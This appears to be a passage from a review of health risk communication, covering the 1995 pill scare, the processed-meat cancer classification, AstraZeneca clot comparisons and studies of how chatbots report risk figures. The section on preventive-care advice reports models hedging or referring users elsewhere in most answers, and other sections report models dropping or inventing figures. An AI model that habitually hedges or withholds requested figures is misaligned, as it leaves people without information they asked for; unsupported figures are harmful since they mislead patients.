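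Both could be true. A woman who threw away her packet in October and started another brand in December would still appear in the records as a pill user. Others may have become pregnant because they switched brands incorrectly, a risk doctors should warn about, according to the general practice study. Del Bono and colleagues had no data on which women had stopped or switched, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

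It is also impossible to separate the effect of the word "twice" from the effect of how the news came out. Mansour and Szarewski (1999) report that many doctors received the official letter only after the media had covered the story, so a worried woman might have phoned a doctor who knew no more than she did. The experiments on relative and absolute figures make it plausible that "8 more in 10,000" would have caused less alarm, but the episode doesn't prove it.

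Most other research contradicts Del Bono and colleagues' claim that later evidence disproved the doubled risk. According to *A Tale as Old as Time*, a review of concerns about contraception, three major studies without industry sponsorship had found the higher risk by the end of 1998, while three sponsored studies had not. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a French study, treats the higher risk as established.

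If the risk was real, the scare also prevented some clots. If 60% of the 1.5 million women moved to older pills, they would have avoided about 130 clots a year on the 1995 figures, or 720 on the later ones, whereas 30,000 extra pregnancies would have caused 30 to 60 clots. The warning may well have reduced clots overall while causing thousands of unplanned pregnancies.

### Processed meat and tobacco

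In October 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, placed processed meat such as bacon and ham in its Group 1, which also contains tobacco and asbestos. IARC's groups reflect how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer in people, not how much cancer it causes. The agency's announcement, PAHO's *IARC evaluates consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015), explained that red meat went into Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", because the evidence from studies of people was limited. If red meat moved to Group 1, it would mean that experts had become more certain that it can cause cancer, though it might be no more dangerous than before.

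According to the announcement, each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of bowel cancer by 18%. If 5 in 100 people would otherwise get bowel cancer in their lifetime, a reasonable round figure for a rich country, then about 6 in 100 would get it if they all ate that much. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten or more. The phrase "in the same group as tobacco" met one condition for a valid comparison, because the evidence for both risks was similarly strong, but it gave no information about the size of either.

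In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) say the announcement caused widespread alarm, largely because it did not make this distinction clear. That is plausible, but they don't measure the alarm or what people believed.

Sales figures give some evidence of whether shoppers changed what they bought. FoodIngredientsFirst's *UK Sales of Processed Meat Down 10% Following WHO Cancer Advice* (2015) reported that British sales of pre-packed sausages in the week of the announcement were 15.7% lower by value than in the same week of 2014. Science Times's *Prepacked Meat Sales Decline Following WHO's Announcement* (2015) reported a fall of 17% for bacon, and falls almost as large for both products a week later. These figures don't show whether sales were already falling before the announcement, and sales by value also drop when shops cut prices.

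American economists later followed sales for just over a year, using scanner data from more than 35,000 shops. For each meat, they built a comparison from other groceries, such as apples and cereal, whose combined prices and sales had tracked the meat's before the announcement. Relative to this comparison, bacon's price was 6.5% lower after the announcement, but shoppers bought 3.6% more bacon, 6.9% more sausage and 6.4% less ham. Only the lower bacon price and higher sausage sales stood out from the changes in unrelated foods.

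Demand may still have fallen if shops had to lower prices to keep selling the same amount. The economists estimate that demand for bacon fell about 2%, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how strongly shoppers respond to price. Beef sales rose significantly, although the same announcement had called red meat probably carcinogenic. British sales dropped sharply for at least two weeks, but there is no clear sign that Americans ate less processed meat over the following year.

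Even a clear fall in bacon sales wouldn't show that shoppers had misunderstood. Sales would fall whether people gave up bacon because they wrongly believed it was as deadly as cigarettes or because they thought one more case of cancer in 100 people was too great a risk for a cooked breakfast.

### Vaccine clots and the pill

In spring 2021, regulators linked AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine to a rare kind of blood clot, which affected about 1 in 250,000 recipients according to early British figures. Officials compared this risk with a more familiar one, that of the contraceptive pill. Devlin (2021), in *Call for conversation about contraceptive pill after AstraZeneca blood clot fears*, quotes Peter Arlett of the European Medicines Agency, who offered the pill as a "benchmark" because it causes four extra clots a year in every 10,000 women. Anthony Harnden, deputy chair of the British government's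 vaccine advisory committee, made a similar comparison on breakfast television. By Haslett's figures, the pill's risk was at least 125 times the vaccine's.

Comparing the vaccine's clot risk with the pill's broke several conditions. The Australian doctor Jenny Doust told SBS that the clots were different. The pill mostly causes clots in the leg, which rarely kill, while the vaccine's clots occurred in the brain and killed about a quarter of the people who had them. Some journalists compared the vaccine with long flights instead, but this has the same fault because those clots also tend to start in the legs.

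The groups differed too. Science Feedback's *Oral contraceptives are a bigger risk factor for blood clot formation* called the comparison numerically accurate but not completely fair, because men and women of all ages received the vaccine. One estimate for people in their twenties was 1.1 clots per 100,000, nearly three times the overall rate, so the average understated the risk for many of the women taking the pill.

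The figures also covered different periods. The Conversation's *Blood clot risks* explains that the two kinds of clot form in different ways, but it compares a rate of 1 in 250,000 vaccine recipients with 1 in 1,000 pill users a year. Doust pointed out that the pill's risk is lower if counted by the day, since 1 in 1,000 a year is 1 in 365,000 a day. A year seems more sensible because nobody takes the pill for just one day, but listeners who aren't told the period may assume that both figures cover the same time.

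According to Haslett, the comparison caused panic and anger among women, some of whom said nobody had ever told them the pill could cause clots. The British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a charity that provides abortions, called the comparison unhelpful. Enright (2021) reports in *If we're concerned about vaccine blood clots* that the charity was worried about another pill scare.

In an informal Instagram poll that April, 38% of 10,193 respondents said the discussion had made them stop taking the pill or consider stopping. The respondents chose to take part, and the question combined stopping with considering it, so we can't tell from the poll how many women stopped. But it does suggest that a comparison meant to make one hazard seem small can make the other seem large, a risk that the experiments on comparators mostly didn't test for.

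### Vaccine clots and COVID-19 clots

Clots caused by COVID-19 are a more relevant comparison, because the vaccine protects against the disease. The University of Oxford's *Risk of rare blood clotting higher for COVID-19 than for vaccines* (2021) reported clots in the veins of the brain in 39 per million patients within two weeks of a COVID-19 diagnosis. The figure was about 5 per million after a first dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine, so it described the risk from COVID-19 as "about 8 times greater".

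The two figures came from different sources. Torjesen notes in *Covid-19*, a *BMJ* news report, that the patclient records were American and that none of the people in them had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. The researchers had not matched patients by age or sex, and they advised caution. The figures also cover different groups, which better data wouldn't change. The 39 per million applies only to people diagnosed with COVID-19, while the 5 per million applies to everyone vaccinated. For someone with a 1 in 10 chance of being diagnosed, the disease carries a risk of about 4 per million, slightly less than the vaccine's. That person might still have good reason to be vaccinated, because COVID-19 does much more harm in other ways.

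*Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2* (Burn, Li and colleagues, 2022) used British records for both vaccination and infection. Brain clots were about four times as frequent as normal after the AstraZeneca vaccine and also after infection, though the infection figure is based on only five cases. The study followed people for 28 days after vaccination and 90 days after infection. Over those periods, there were about 3 extra clots per million people vaccinated and 9 per million infected, a ratio of 3 instead of 8.

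The gap between infection and vaccination was much larger for vein clots of all kinds, which were 12% more frequent than normal after vaccination and seven times as frequent after infection. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism* (Hippisley-Cox, Patone and colleagues, 2021) met the conditions better because it used the same population and time windows for both. In the second week, vein clots were 10% more frequent than normal after the vaccine and nearly 14 times as frequent after a positive test. The claim that COVID-19 causes far more clots than the vaccine is therefore well supported, but the figure of "8 times" for brain clots is not.

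### The Winton Centre's charts

The Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk, compared the vaccine's harm with its benefit to the same people. Its charts in *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) show, for every 100,000 people of a given age, how many would have a clot and how many the vaccine would keep out of intensive care over 16 weeks. The charts define low exposure to the virus as 2 infections per 10,000 people a day, roughly the British level in March 2021, and high exposure as 20, the level at the peak of the second wave.

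| Age | Clots caused | Intensive care admissions prevented, low exposure | Intensive care admissions prevented, high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 |

Clots linked to the vaccine outnumbered the admissions it prevented only among people in their twenties with low exposure. Britain's vaccine committee recommended offering under-30s an alternative, and Torjesen says it based that decision on a comparison of this kind.

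The charts met the conditions that the pill comparison did not. Both sides used the same age group and the same 100,000 people, and both mattered to someone deciding whether to be vaccinated. The outcomes matched only roughly, because the centre chose intensive care as about as serious as a clot. The periods could not match, because the risk of a clot comes once while protection continues. For people in their twenties, the result depended on the choice of 16 weeks. At the same exposure, vaccination would have prevented 1.1 admissions over 22 weeks, equal to the number of clots.

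The Winton Centre explained on its website that protection would keep accumulating, and that the charts left out long COVID, less severe hospital cases and the benefit of not infecting others, but a reader who saw only a chart would have missed this. The first version of the charts also labelled the clots "serious harms", and The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) repeated the label. The centre's May update, *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021), mentioned the other harms and benefits on the chart itself.

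*Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19* (Felgendreff, Siegers and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments that tested versions of the charts in Germany, where many people distrusted the vaccine. In the first, with 824 people, those who saw a chart rated vaccination as less risky (3.63 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.18 for those who saw none), but they were no more willing to have the vaccine. Whether the chart showed low or high exposure also made no difference, although the benefit was about nine times larger at high exposure. By contrast, in the trial of an imaginary vaccine, a comparison with car deaths had slightly raised willingness, even though it was irrelevant to the decision.

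Unchanged willingness isn't necessarily a failure, because an average across all ages could hide sensible changes in both directions. The low-exposure chart gave a 65-year-old a strong reason to accept the vaccine and a 25-year-old a reason to wait for another. The second experiment is more worrying. Its 986 participants rated how likely they were to get a clot from the vaccine, on a scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The average rating was close to the middle of the scale both for those who had seen the figures (3.81) and for those who had not (3.87), although the charts put the risk at about 1 in 100,000 or less. Felgendreff and colleagues suggest that the charts' design may have contributed, because the icons showed the people harmed or helped but not the 100,000 they came from.

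## Tests of how language models report risk figures

Most tests of chatbots on health questions check whether the answers are medically correct. A few instead check whether answers include risk figures, whether models keep the figures when summarising a document, and whether models use words such as "rare" for risks of the right size. Four such tests appeared in 2025 and 2026. Some used models from early 2024, and newer versions have since replaced most of the models in all four.

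A language model may omit a figure or get it wrong because it lacks the ability to give it or because of a habit of style. A model that never learned how many deaths mammography prevents can't report the number. Another may be able to report it but write "a small benefit" instead, perhaps because its training favoured gentle, readable prose. Changing the instruction often shows which cause applies. If adding one sentence to the prompt produces the right figure, the model was already able to give it.

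### Whether answers give figures at all

In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) tested three models that were free to use in Germany in the summer of 2024. These were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large, which Mistral AI offered as Le Chat. The questions were about mammography, which uses X-rays to look for breast cancer, and the PSA test for prostate cancer.

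According to the researchers, someone deciding about screening needs six kinds of information: the possible benefits and harms, what each probability refers to, the size of the benefit, the size of the harm, the quality of the evidence, and the meaning of a positive result. For each kind, they wrote prompts at three levels of expertise. For the size of the benefit, for example, they asked about the advantage in the least informed prompt, a probability in the next, and an absolute effect in the expert prompt. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they sent every prompt to each model 20 times and collected 2,160 answers.

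Raters scored the answers with two checklists. One comes from *MAPPinfo* (Kasper, Lühnen and colleagues, 2023) and was developed for leaflets and websites. It has 19 items, each worth up to two points in this test.

| MAPPinfo items | What earns points | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | the intended readers; the aim of supporting an informed choice | 4 |
| Transparency | authors, funding, conflicts of interest, date, sources, search method | 12 |
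| Content | an explanation of the disease, the options and the uncertainty of statistics | 6 |
| Figures | adequate presentation of how common the disease is, the benefit, the harm and the accuracy of the test | 8 |
| Presentation | neutral language, no anecdotes, suitable graphics, both gains and losses | 8 |

Only 8 of the 38 points in MAPPinfo concern figures, while 12 concern transparency. A chatbot could describe a risk perfectly and still lose most of those 12, since its answer has no named author or funder. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot reports risk figures badly.

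The other checklist, ebmNucleus, is more relevant here. Rebitschek and colleagues derived it from a German guideline on health information, leaving out items that hardly apply to chatbots, such as authorship. The six kinds of information are worth up to three points each and account for 18 of the 27 points. The remaining points come from yes-or-no items, such as whether the answer refers the reader to further support. To get full marks on the meaning of a positive result, an answer had to give the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. It scored zero if it mentioned no limits of the test, or only that the test can miss cancers.

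Even with expert prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half of the maximum, and Le Chat did somewhat better. The level of expertise in the prompts had a very large effect on ebmNucleus scores and a smaller one on MAPPinfo scores, as expected, because the expert prompts asked for what ebmNucleus counts. The models gave more information when the question named what was missing, so part of the problem was that they left it out by default. But a model that fails to give an absolute effect when asked directly probably doesn't have the figure or can't connect it with the question.

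Few patients write prompts the way an expert does. In October 2024, Rebitschek and colleagues asked 300 adults who roughly matched the British population to use one of the same models to find out about breast or prostate cancer screening. Each person could send up to four prompts and sent three on average. Half of the prompts had seven words or fewer. Without help, participants got answers that scored about 17% of the maximum on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus.

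About half of the participants first saw a short tip telling them to find out their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were. The tip raised scores a little on both checklists, but they stayed well below the standard. It lengthened the average prompt by only about one word, from 7.3 to 8.2, so many people may have read it and still typed much the same question they would have typed without it. Among those who saw no tip, people with more education and more experience of chatbots got better answers. Those who often used chatbots for health questions got worse ones, which is hard to explain and could easily be due to something other than frequent use.

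The 13% figure makes the answers look worse than they were, because participants had to learn about screening in general, while two-thirds of the ebmNucleus points depended on details of mammography or the PSA test. Someone who types "tell me about breast cancer screening" may get a reasonable answer that covers several tests without giving numbers for any of them. The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement on the 2,160 answers was about 0.4 on both checklists, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A more experienced rater settled the differences.

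Official cancer screening materials are not much better. In *Quality Assessment of Official Online Cancer Screening Information Materials in Europe*, Kerschner, Harlfinger and colleagues (2026) used MAPPinfo to rate 182 websites and brochures from 26 countries. The average score was 25.7%. Only 15.4% of the materials presented the benefits of screening adequately in numbers, and only 13.2% did so for the harms. The average is only loosely comparable with the chatbots' 17%, because the standard MAPPinfo score counts the items on figures twice and the European materials covered different cancers. Still, a model trained on such pages, or given them through search, will have few figures to repeat.

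Nickel, Ayre and colleagues (2025) rated the same generation of ChatGPT much higher in *Are AI chatbots concordant with evidence-based cancer screening recommendations?*, because they measured something different. In March 2024 they put seven questions about breast and prostate screening to GPT-3.5, and its answers fully met 43 of 60 criteria (72%). An answer could meet these criteria by correctly mentioning a benefit or harm, such as false alarms, without giving the number of false alarms. On prostate screening, ChatGPT met none of the six criteria about benefits and fully met 22 of the other 24, nearly all of which concerned harms, but its answers didn't say how often those harms occur.

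### Figures lost from a document

It is fairer to give a model the risk figures in a test if it may not have learned them. *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries* (Ahamed, Ash and Matthews, 2026) took this approach with six procedures, including chemotherapy, CT scans and liver biopsy. For each, the researchers found a patient article from Harvard Health Publishing and a research paper with risk figures that the article lacked. They asked ChatGPT to explain the risks as a doctor would to an average patient, in easy language and within a word limit. They used GPT-4 in December 2024 and later repeated the test on GPT-5.

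When ChatGPT had only the research paper, it removed every percentage. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients, fatigue in 90%, nausea in 77%, hair loss in 76% and vomiting in 75%. ChatGPT wrote that patients "may feel very tired or weak" and listed the other effects without numbers. "May" is true of a symptom that 95% of patients get, but most readers would take it to mean a much lower chance.

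Given both documents and the same instruction, ChatGPT again included none of the papers' 30 figures. Ahamed and colleagues then named both files in the instruction and told ChatGPT that it could include useful details from the paper if they made the explanation clearer or added important risk information. With this instruction, it included 27 of the 30. GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

This is the clearest case of a model leaving out numbers as a habit of style. The new instruction only allowed numbers and didn't ask for them, yet ChatGPT copied 27 figures, so it was able to find them. The two failures probably had different causes. When ChatGPT had both documents and the original instruction, it also left out all 13 side effects and all 7 research findings that only the papers contained, so it seems to have worked from the patient article alone. When it had only the paper, it could not have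 overlooked the source, but it passed on the content without the numbers, presumably because the instruction asked for something easy to understand. The experiments on words and numbers suggest that this simplification makes the risk harder to judge.

The test has weaknesses, although an effect this large is probably real despite them. Ahamed and colleagues ran each condition only once per model and procedure, and a second person checked only the chemotherapy coding. They also describe the chat sessions inconsistently, saying in one place that every condition had a fresh session and in another that the two conditions with both documents shared a channel. If ChatGPT's earlier summary was still in the conversation, the request for more detail may have worked partly as a correction.

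A high transfer rate also doesn't mean the explanation is good. The chemotherapy paper discussed fasting before treatment, and the scoring counted any mention of fasting as a success, whether or not it belonged in a short talk about risks. The figure of 95% who felt weak also lacks a baseline, which matters because many people with cancer feel weak before they start chemotherapy. The test measured only part of faithfulness and didn't measure appropriateness.

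### What "rare" and "common" stand for

A model that avoids numbers has to describe risks in words, and some of these words have official meanings in European medicine. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the European Union must submit a summary of the medicine's characteristics, under the rules in the European Commission's *A Guideline on Summary of Product Characteristics (SmPC)* (2009). The European Medicines Agency's template for these summaries sorts side effects into five categories by frequency. "Very common" means at least 1 in 10 patients, "common" from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10, "uncommon" from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, "rare" from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000, and "very rare" less than 1 in 10,000.

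Most people take words for probability to mean much larger risks than intended. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) tested whether chatbots do the same. In March 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what ten terms meant, phrasing the questions as a patient might. Some questions mentioned a serious condition and some a mild one, and some sounded anxious.

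Most answers contained no number. ChatGPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of 800 answers, Gemini in 93.0%, Grok in 76.1% and Claude in 30.9%. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of an answer without a number by 4.6, and a serious condition multiplied them by 3.3. Claude's share of answers without a number rose to 42.8% with anxious wording. Answers to anxiously worded questions were also 69% longer.

This too looks like default behavior. Jackson and colleagues next added a system message, which is an instruction the patient doesn't see. It required a single probability, and all four models gave one. The table compares the models' average answers to calmly worded questions about mild conditions with averages from earlier studies of people.

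| Term | European range | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 58.7% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |

Every model put "common", "uncommon" and "rare" above the top of the European range for each term. If a leaflet listed headache as common because 5% of patients get one, ChatGPT-4o's figure for "common" would be nearly eight times too high, and Gemini's 13 times too high. In 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term, the number also changed significantly with the tone of the question or the severity of the condition, neither of which affects the meaning of a term like "rare" in a leaflet.

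Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models were closer to lay readers than to the official guidance, but this depends on the model and on how one measures closeness. For "common", Claude's 16.5% is 6.5 percentage points above the European limit and 42 points below the human average, while Gemini's figure is close to that average. For "rare", the models' average of 4.2% is nearer to the official limit than to the human figure in percentage points, but it is 42 times the limit and a little under half the human figure. Ratios seem the better measure for small risks, since the difference between 0.1% and 4.2% matters a lot to someone deciding whether to take a drug.

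These wrong numbers are harder to attribute to ability or habit than the missing ones. Forcing the models to answer didn't produce the official range, so reluctance can't explain the errors. The models may not have known the European definitions, or they may have known them but taken the question to be about ordinary English, in which case an average of how people use the word is a sensible answer. Mentioning a European leaflet in the question would help show which explanation is right.

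*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on newer models. It tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranked the expressions as people do, but tended to give them higher probabilities than people do. For "possible", the models' figure was about 51%, compared with 37% for people. In Jackson and colleagues' medical questions, the model figure for "possible" was lower than the human one (30% against 43%), so the direction of the error may depend on the context or the models.

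Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points, and GPT-5.4 nano, a very small model, was off by 26.8, slightly worse than answering "50" every time. Because the error shrinks so much from small models to large ones in the same family, it looks like a limit of ability that the largest models have mostly overcome.

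These results don't cover the words that medicine leaflets use for how often side effects occur. The 11 expressions tested did not include "rare" or "common", and the models had to answer in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so they could not answer 0.1%, the upper limit for a "rare" side effect. An average error of 4.5 points is small on that scale, but it is 45 times that limit.

### Words for likelihood and words for uncertainty

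Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether models can put into words both how likely an event is and how uncertain that estimate is. They simulated 100 forecasts of events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights. Each forecast was a list of 100 probabilities scattered around a most likely value between 5% and 95%, more widely in some forecasts than in others. The model chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

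The calibration score checks whether a model uses stronger phrases for larger values. It compares every pair of forecasts to which the model gave different phrases. A pair earns 1 if the forecast with the stronger phrase has the larger value, 0.5 if the values are equal, and 0 if they are the wrong way round. The average is then lowered if the model used only some of the seven phrases:

Calibration score = (points earned ÷ number of pairs) × (log of phrases used ÷ log of 7)

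Suppose a model calls forecasts of 15% and 45% "unlikely", calls forecasts of 35% and 75% "likely", and uses no other phrases. Three of the four pairs of an "unlikely" and a "likely" forecast are in the right order, but the model gave 45% a weaker phrase than 35%, so the average is 0.75. Multiplying this by 0.36, the factor for using two of the seven phrases, gives a score of 0.27. Even with no mistakes, a model that used two phrases would score 0.36, less than the roughly 0.5 it would get by choosing among all seven at random.

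| Model | Likelihood | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Six of the nine models are small, with four to eight billion parameters, and only GPT-5.4 was a leading commercial model when the researchers tested it. Its result for likelihood is excellent, and it chose the same phrase every time it was given the same forecast.

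The score measures only whether a model uses stronger phrases for larger chances, so a model could call a 45% chance "very likely" without losing points. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the phrases with probability ranges that experts had set for them. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and most of the others by 24 to 41. All nine models tended to choose phrases that overstated the likelihood.

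No model scored above 0.37 on uncertainty. The models used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" however scattered the values were. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suspected at first that the models were failing to work out the scatter from a list of 100 numbers, so they repeated the test with the summary figures in the prompt. This did not change GPT-5.4's score and slightly lowered the scores of several smaller models. The models therefore seem to have difficulty turning a known amount of uncertainty into words.

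The score of 0.37 is probably too low. It measures uncertainty by a simulation setting called the concentration, and two forecasts with the same concentration can have quite different scatter. At the lowest concentration in the test, the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points for a forecast centred on 45% but only 3.5 points for one centred on 5%. A model that called the second forecast more certain would have described the numbers correctly but lost points. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers by scatter instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. A model that used only three of the seven phrases, but in perfect order, would get 0.56, so GPT-5.4 may have ranked the forecasts rather well while using few of the phrases.

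The test also gave the models little reason to use the most extreme phrases at the uncertain end of the scale. Even in the most scattered forecasts, nearly all the values lay within about 14 points of the centre, and few people would call a chance of between 31% and 59% "completely uncertain". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues accept that some of the models' moderation may be appropriate restraint. But the models also rarely chose "highly certain" for the tightest forecasts, where the values differed by only a few points, and restraint doesn't justify that. So the fault is partly real, but this test can't show how much of it is inability and how much is caution.

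The good result matters less for medical risks, because the lowest likelihood in the test was 5%, which is already "common" by the European definition. A model can distinguish perfectly between "unlikely" and "likely" and still have no suitable words for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the range in which most of the alarming side effects fall. The models also had to choose from a fixed list, whereas a chatbot can write the number.

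### Less hedging in 2026

The clearest sign of change comes from a study of models' advice rather than their risk figures, *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026). Johnson and Gaissmaier compared chatbot answers with all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that grades screening tests and other preventive care. They invented a suitable patient for each recommendation, such as a 70-year-old man with a history of smoking who asks about screening for a swollen artery. They tested 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, including three from the first round.

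The best model in 2025 agreed with the panel in 66.9% of cases. The best in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed in 87.8%. GPT-4.1 was tested in both rounds and scored 59% and 60%, so the improvement comes from the newer models. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised the best result to 96%.

Most of the disagreements arose because the models avoided a definite answer. In 2025, 98% of all answers hedged or sent the user elsewhere, and in 2026 84.7% did. Johnson and Gaissmaier also made the models give each measure one of the panel's five grades, so they could not hedge. The best model then matched the panel in 85.9% of cases in 2025 and 94.4% in 2026. The models' knowledge improved over the year, but their tendency to hedge weakened even more. The best result was 19 percentage points higher when hedging was impossible in 2025, and less than 7 points higher in 2026.

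The models did worst on the 58 measures for which the panel says there is too little evidence to recommend for or against. Across all models, answers on these measures matched the panel's position in only 28% of cases in 2025 and 41% in 2026. The models hedged often, but advising someone to discuss a test with a doctor doesn't tell them that nobody knows whether the test does more good than harm. As with the phrases for uncertainty, the models sounded cautious without reporting how strong the evidence was.

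Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged all these answers. It usually reached the same verdict when it judged an answer twice, but it could have made the same mistakes both times. Checking whether an answer agrees with a recommendation also doesn't test how it reports figures. "Yes, you should have the scan" would match the panel's recommendation without telling the man how much the scan lowers his risk of dying.

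### Figures that have no support

As models give numbers more often, wrong numbers become a bigger concern than missing ones. In April 2026, Jiang, Wang and colleagues asked five public chatbots 53 questions about lung cancer survival, recurrence and treatment (*Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, 2026). Five health professionals judged whether each answer was safe, without knowing which chatbot had written it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of safe answers at 91%, followed by ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4 Thinking) at 79%, Microsoft Copilot at 77%, ByteDance's Doubao at 70% and DeepSeek at 62%. Only the difference between Gemini and DeepSeek was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

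Of the 265 answers, 64 were unsafe. In 10 of these the main problem was an unsupported or inaccurate figure, and in 13 it was too much certainty about the patient's future or the chance of a cure. Another 17 took too little account of the individual patient or lacked safeguards. An answer could also count as unsafe because it didn't state that AI can't replace a doctor's advice, even if every figure in it was right.

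A patient would have struggled to spot the bad figures. Jiang and colleagues also scored the answers for named authors, sources, dates and disclosures, and no chatbot's median was above 2.8 out of 4, with ChatGPT's at 1.6. A month later, *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (2026) reported similarly mixed results. Of 110 answers about blood vessel disease and surgery, 107 got the top score for agreement with guidelines, but readers had little means of checking them and many were hard to read. Since nearly every answer got the top score, that scale can't show which chatbot is better or how much they could still improve.

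Unsupported figures seem to reflect a limit of ability more than the missing percentages did. Permission to use a paper's numbers helped ChatGPT because the numbers were in the paper. Permission can't help a model that has no source for a survival rate, and telling it to always give a figure could make the problem worse. None of these studies covers a model released after mid-2026, so the problem may have shrunk since. The error rate among answers that gave a figure was almost certainly higher than the 4% implied by 10 bad figures in 265 answers, because some of the questions were about lifestyle or emotional worries and hardly called for a number.

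## Dose comparisons in chatbot answers about radiation and other exposures

Researchers have studied how chatbots explain doses to patients more closely for radiation than for any other exposure. In two linked studies, they printed ChatGPT's answers in full, so anyone can check what it did with the numbers.

### Ratings by experts and patients

*Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* (Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) built on a 2024 study by some of the same researchers. For the earlier study, they collected 12 patient questions about medical radiation, with their answers, from the websites of hospitals and official bodies, and put the same questions to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Twelve experts (four radiologists, four medical physicists and four radiographers) rated all the answers from 1 to 7 without knowing who had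 written them. ChatGPT averaged 5.4 for scientific adequacy and the websites 5.3. The experts thought the public would find the websites' answers slightly easier to understand, but no difference in quality was statistically significant. With so few raters, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

In *ChatGPT versus Radiology Institutional Websites*, a letter to the journal, Crimì, Sussan and D'Alessandro objected that no patients had rated the answers, although patients would be the ones using them. The researchers replied that they had needed to check the science first and that a study with patients was under way.

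Jankowski and colleagues ran their study between December 2024 and March 2025 in hospital waiting rooms in Switzerland, the United States and Lebanon. Each of 328 patients read two answers to one of five questions from the earlier study, one by ChatGPT and one from an official website, labelled "Author A" and "Author B". Patients rated ChatGPT's answers higher, by an estimated 0.70 points out of 7 for satisfaction, 0.65 for trust, 0.51 for reassurance and 0.27 for ease of understanding. The researchers did not test whether patients understood the size of any risk, and they relied on the earlier study for the accuracy of the answers.

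Setting the two studies side by side gives a less comfortable result. The table shows average ratings out of 7.

| Question | Patients' trust: ChatGPT | Patients' trust: official text | Experts on the science: ChatGPT | Experts on the science: official text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of radiation from interventional procedures | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Worry about many past scans | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
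| Waiting to conceive after X-rays | 5.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Breastfeeding after a CT scan with contrast | 5.3 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| How radiation can treat cancer | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT's lead in trust was largest on conception and breastfeeding, the only two questions on which the experts had rated the science in the official answers higher. Five questions are too few to establish a pattern, but there was no sign that patients put more trust in answers with better science.

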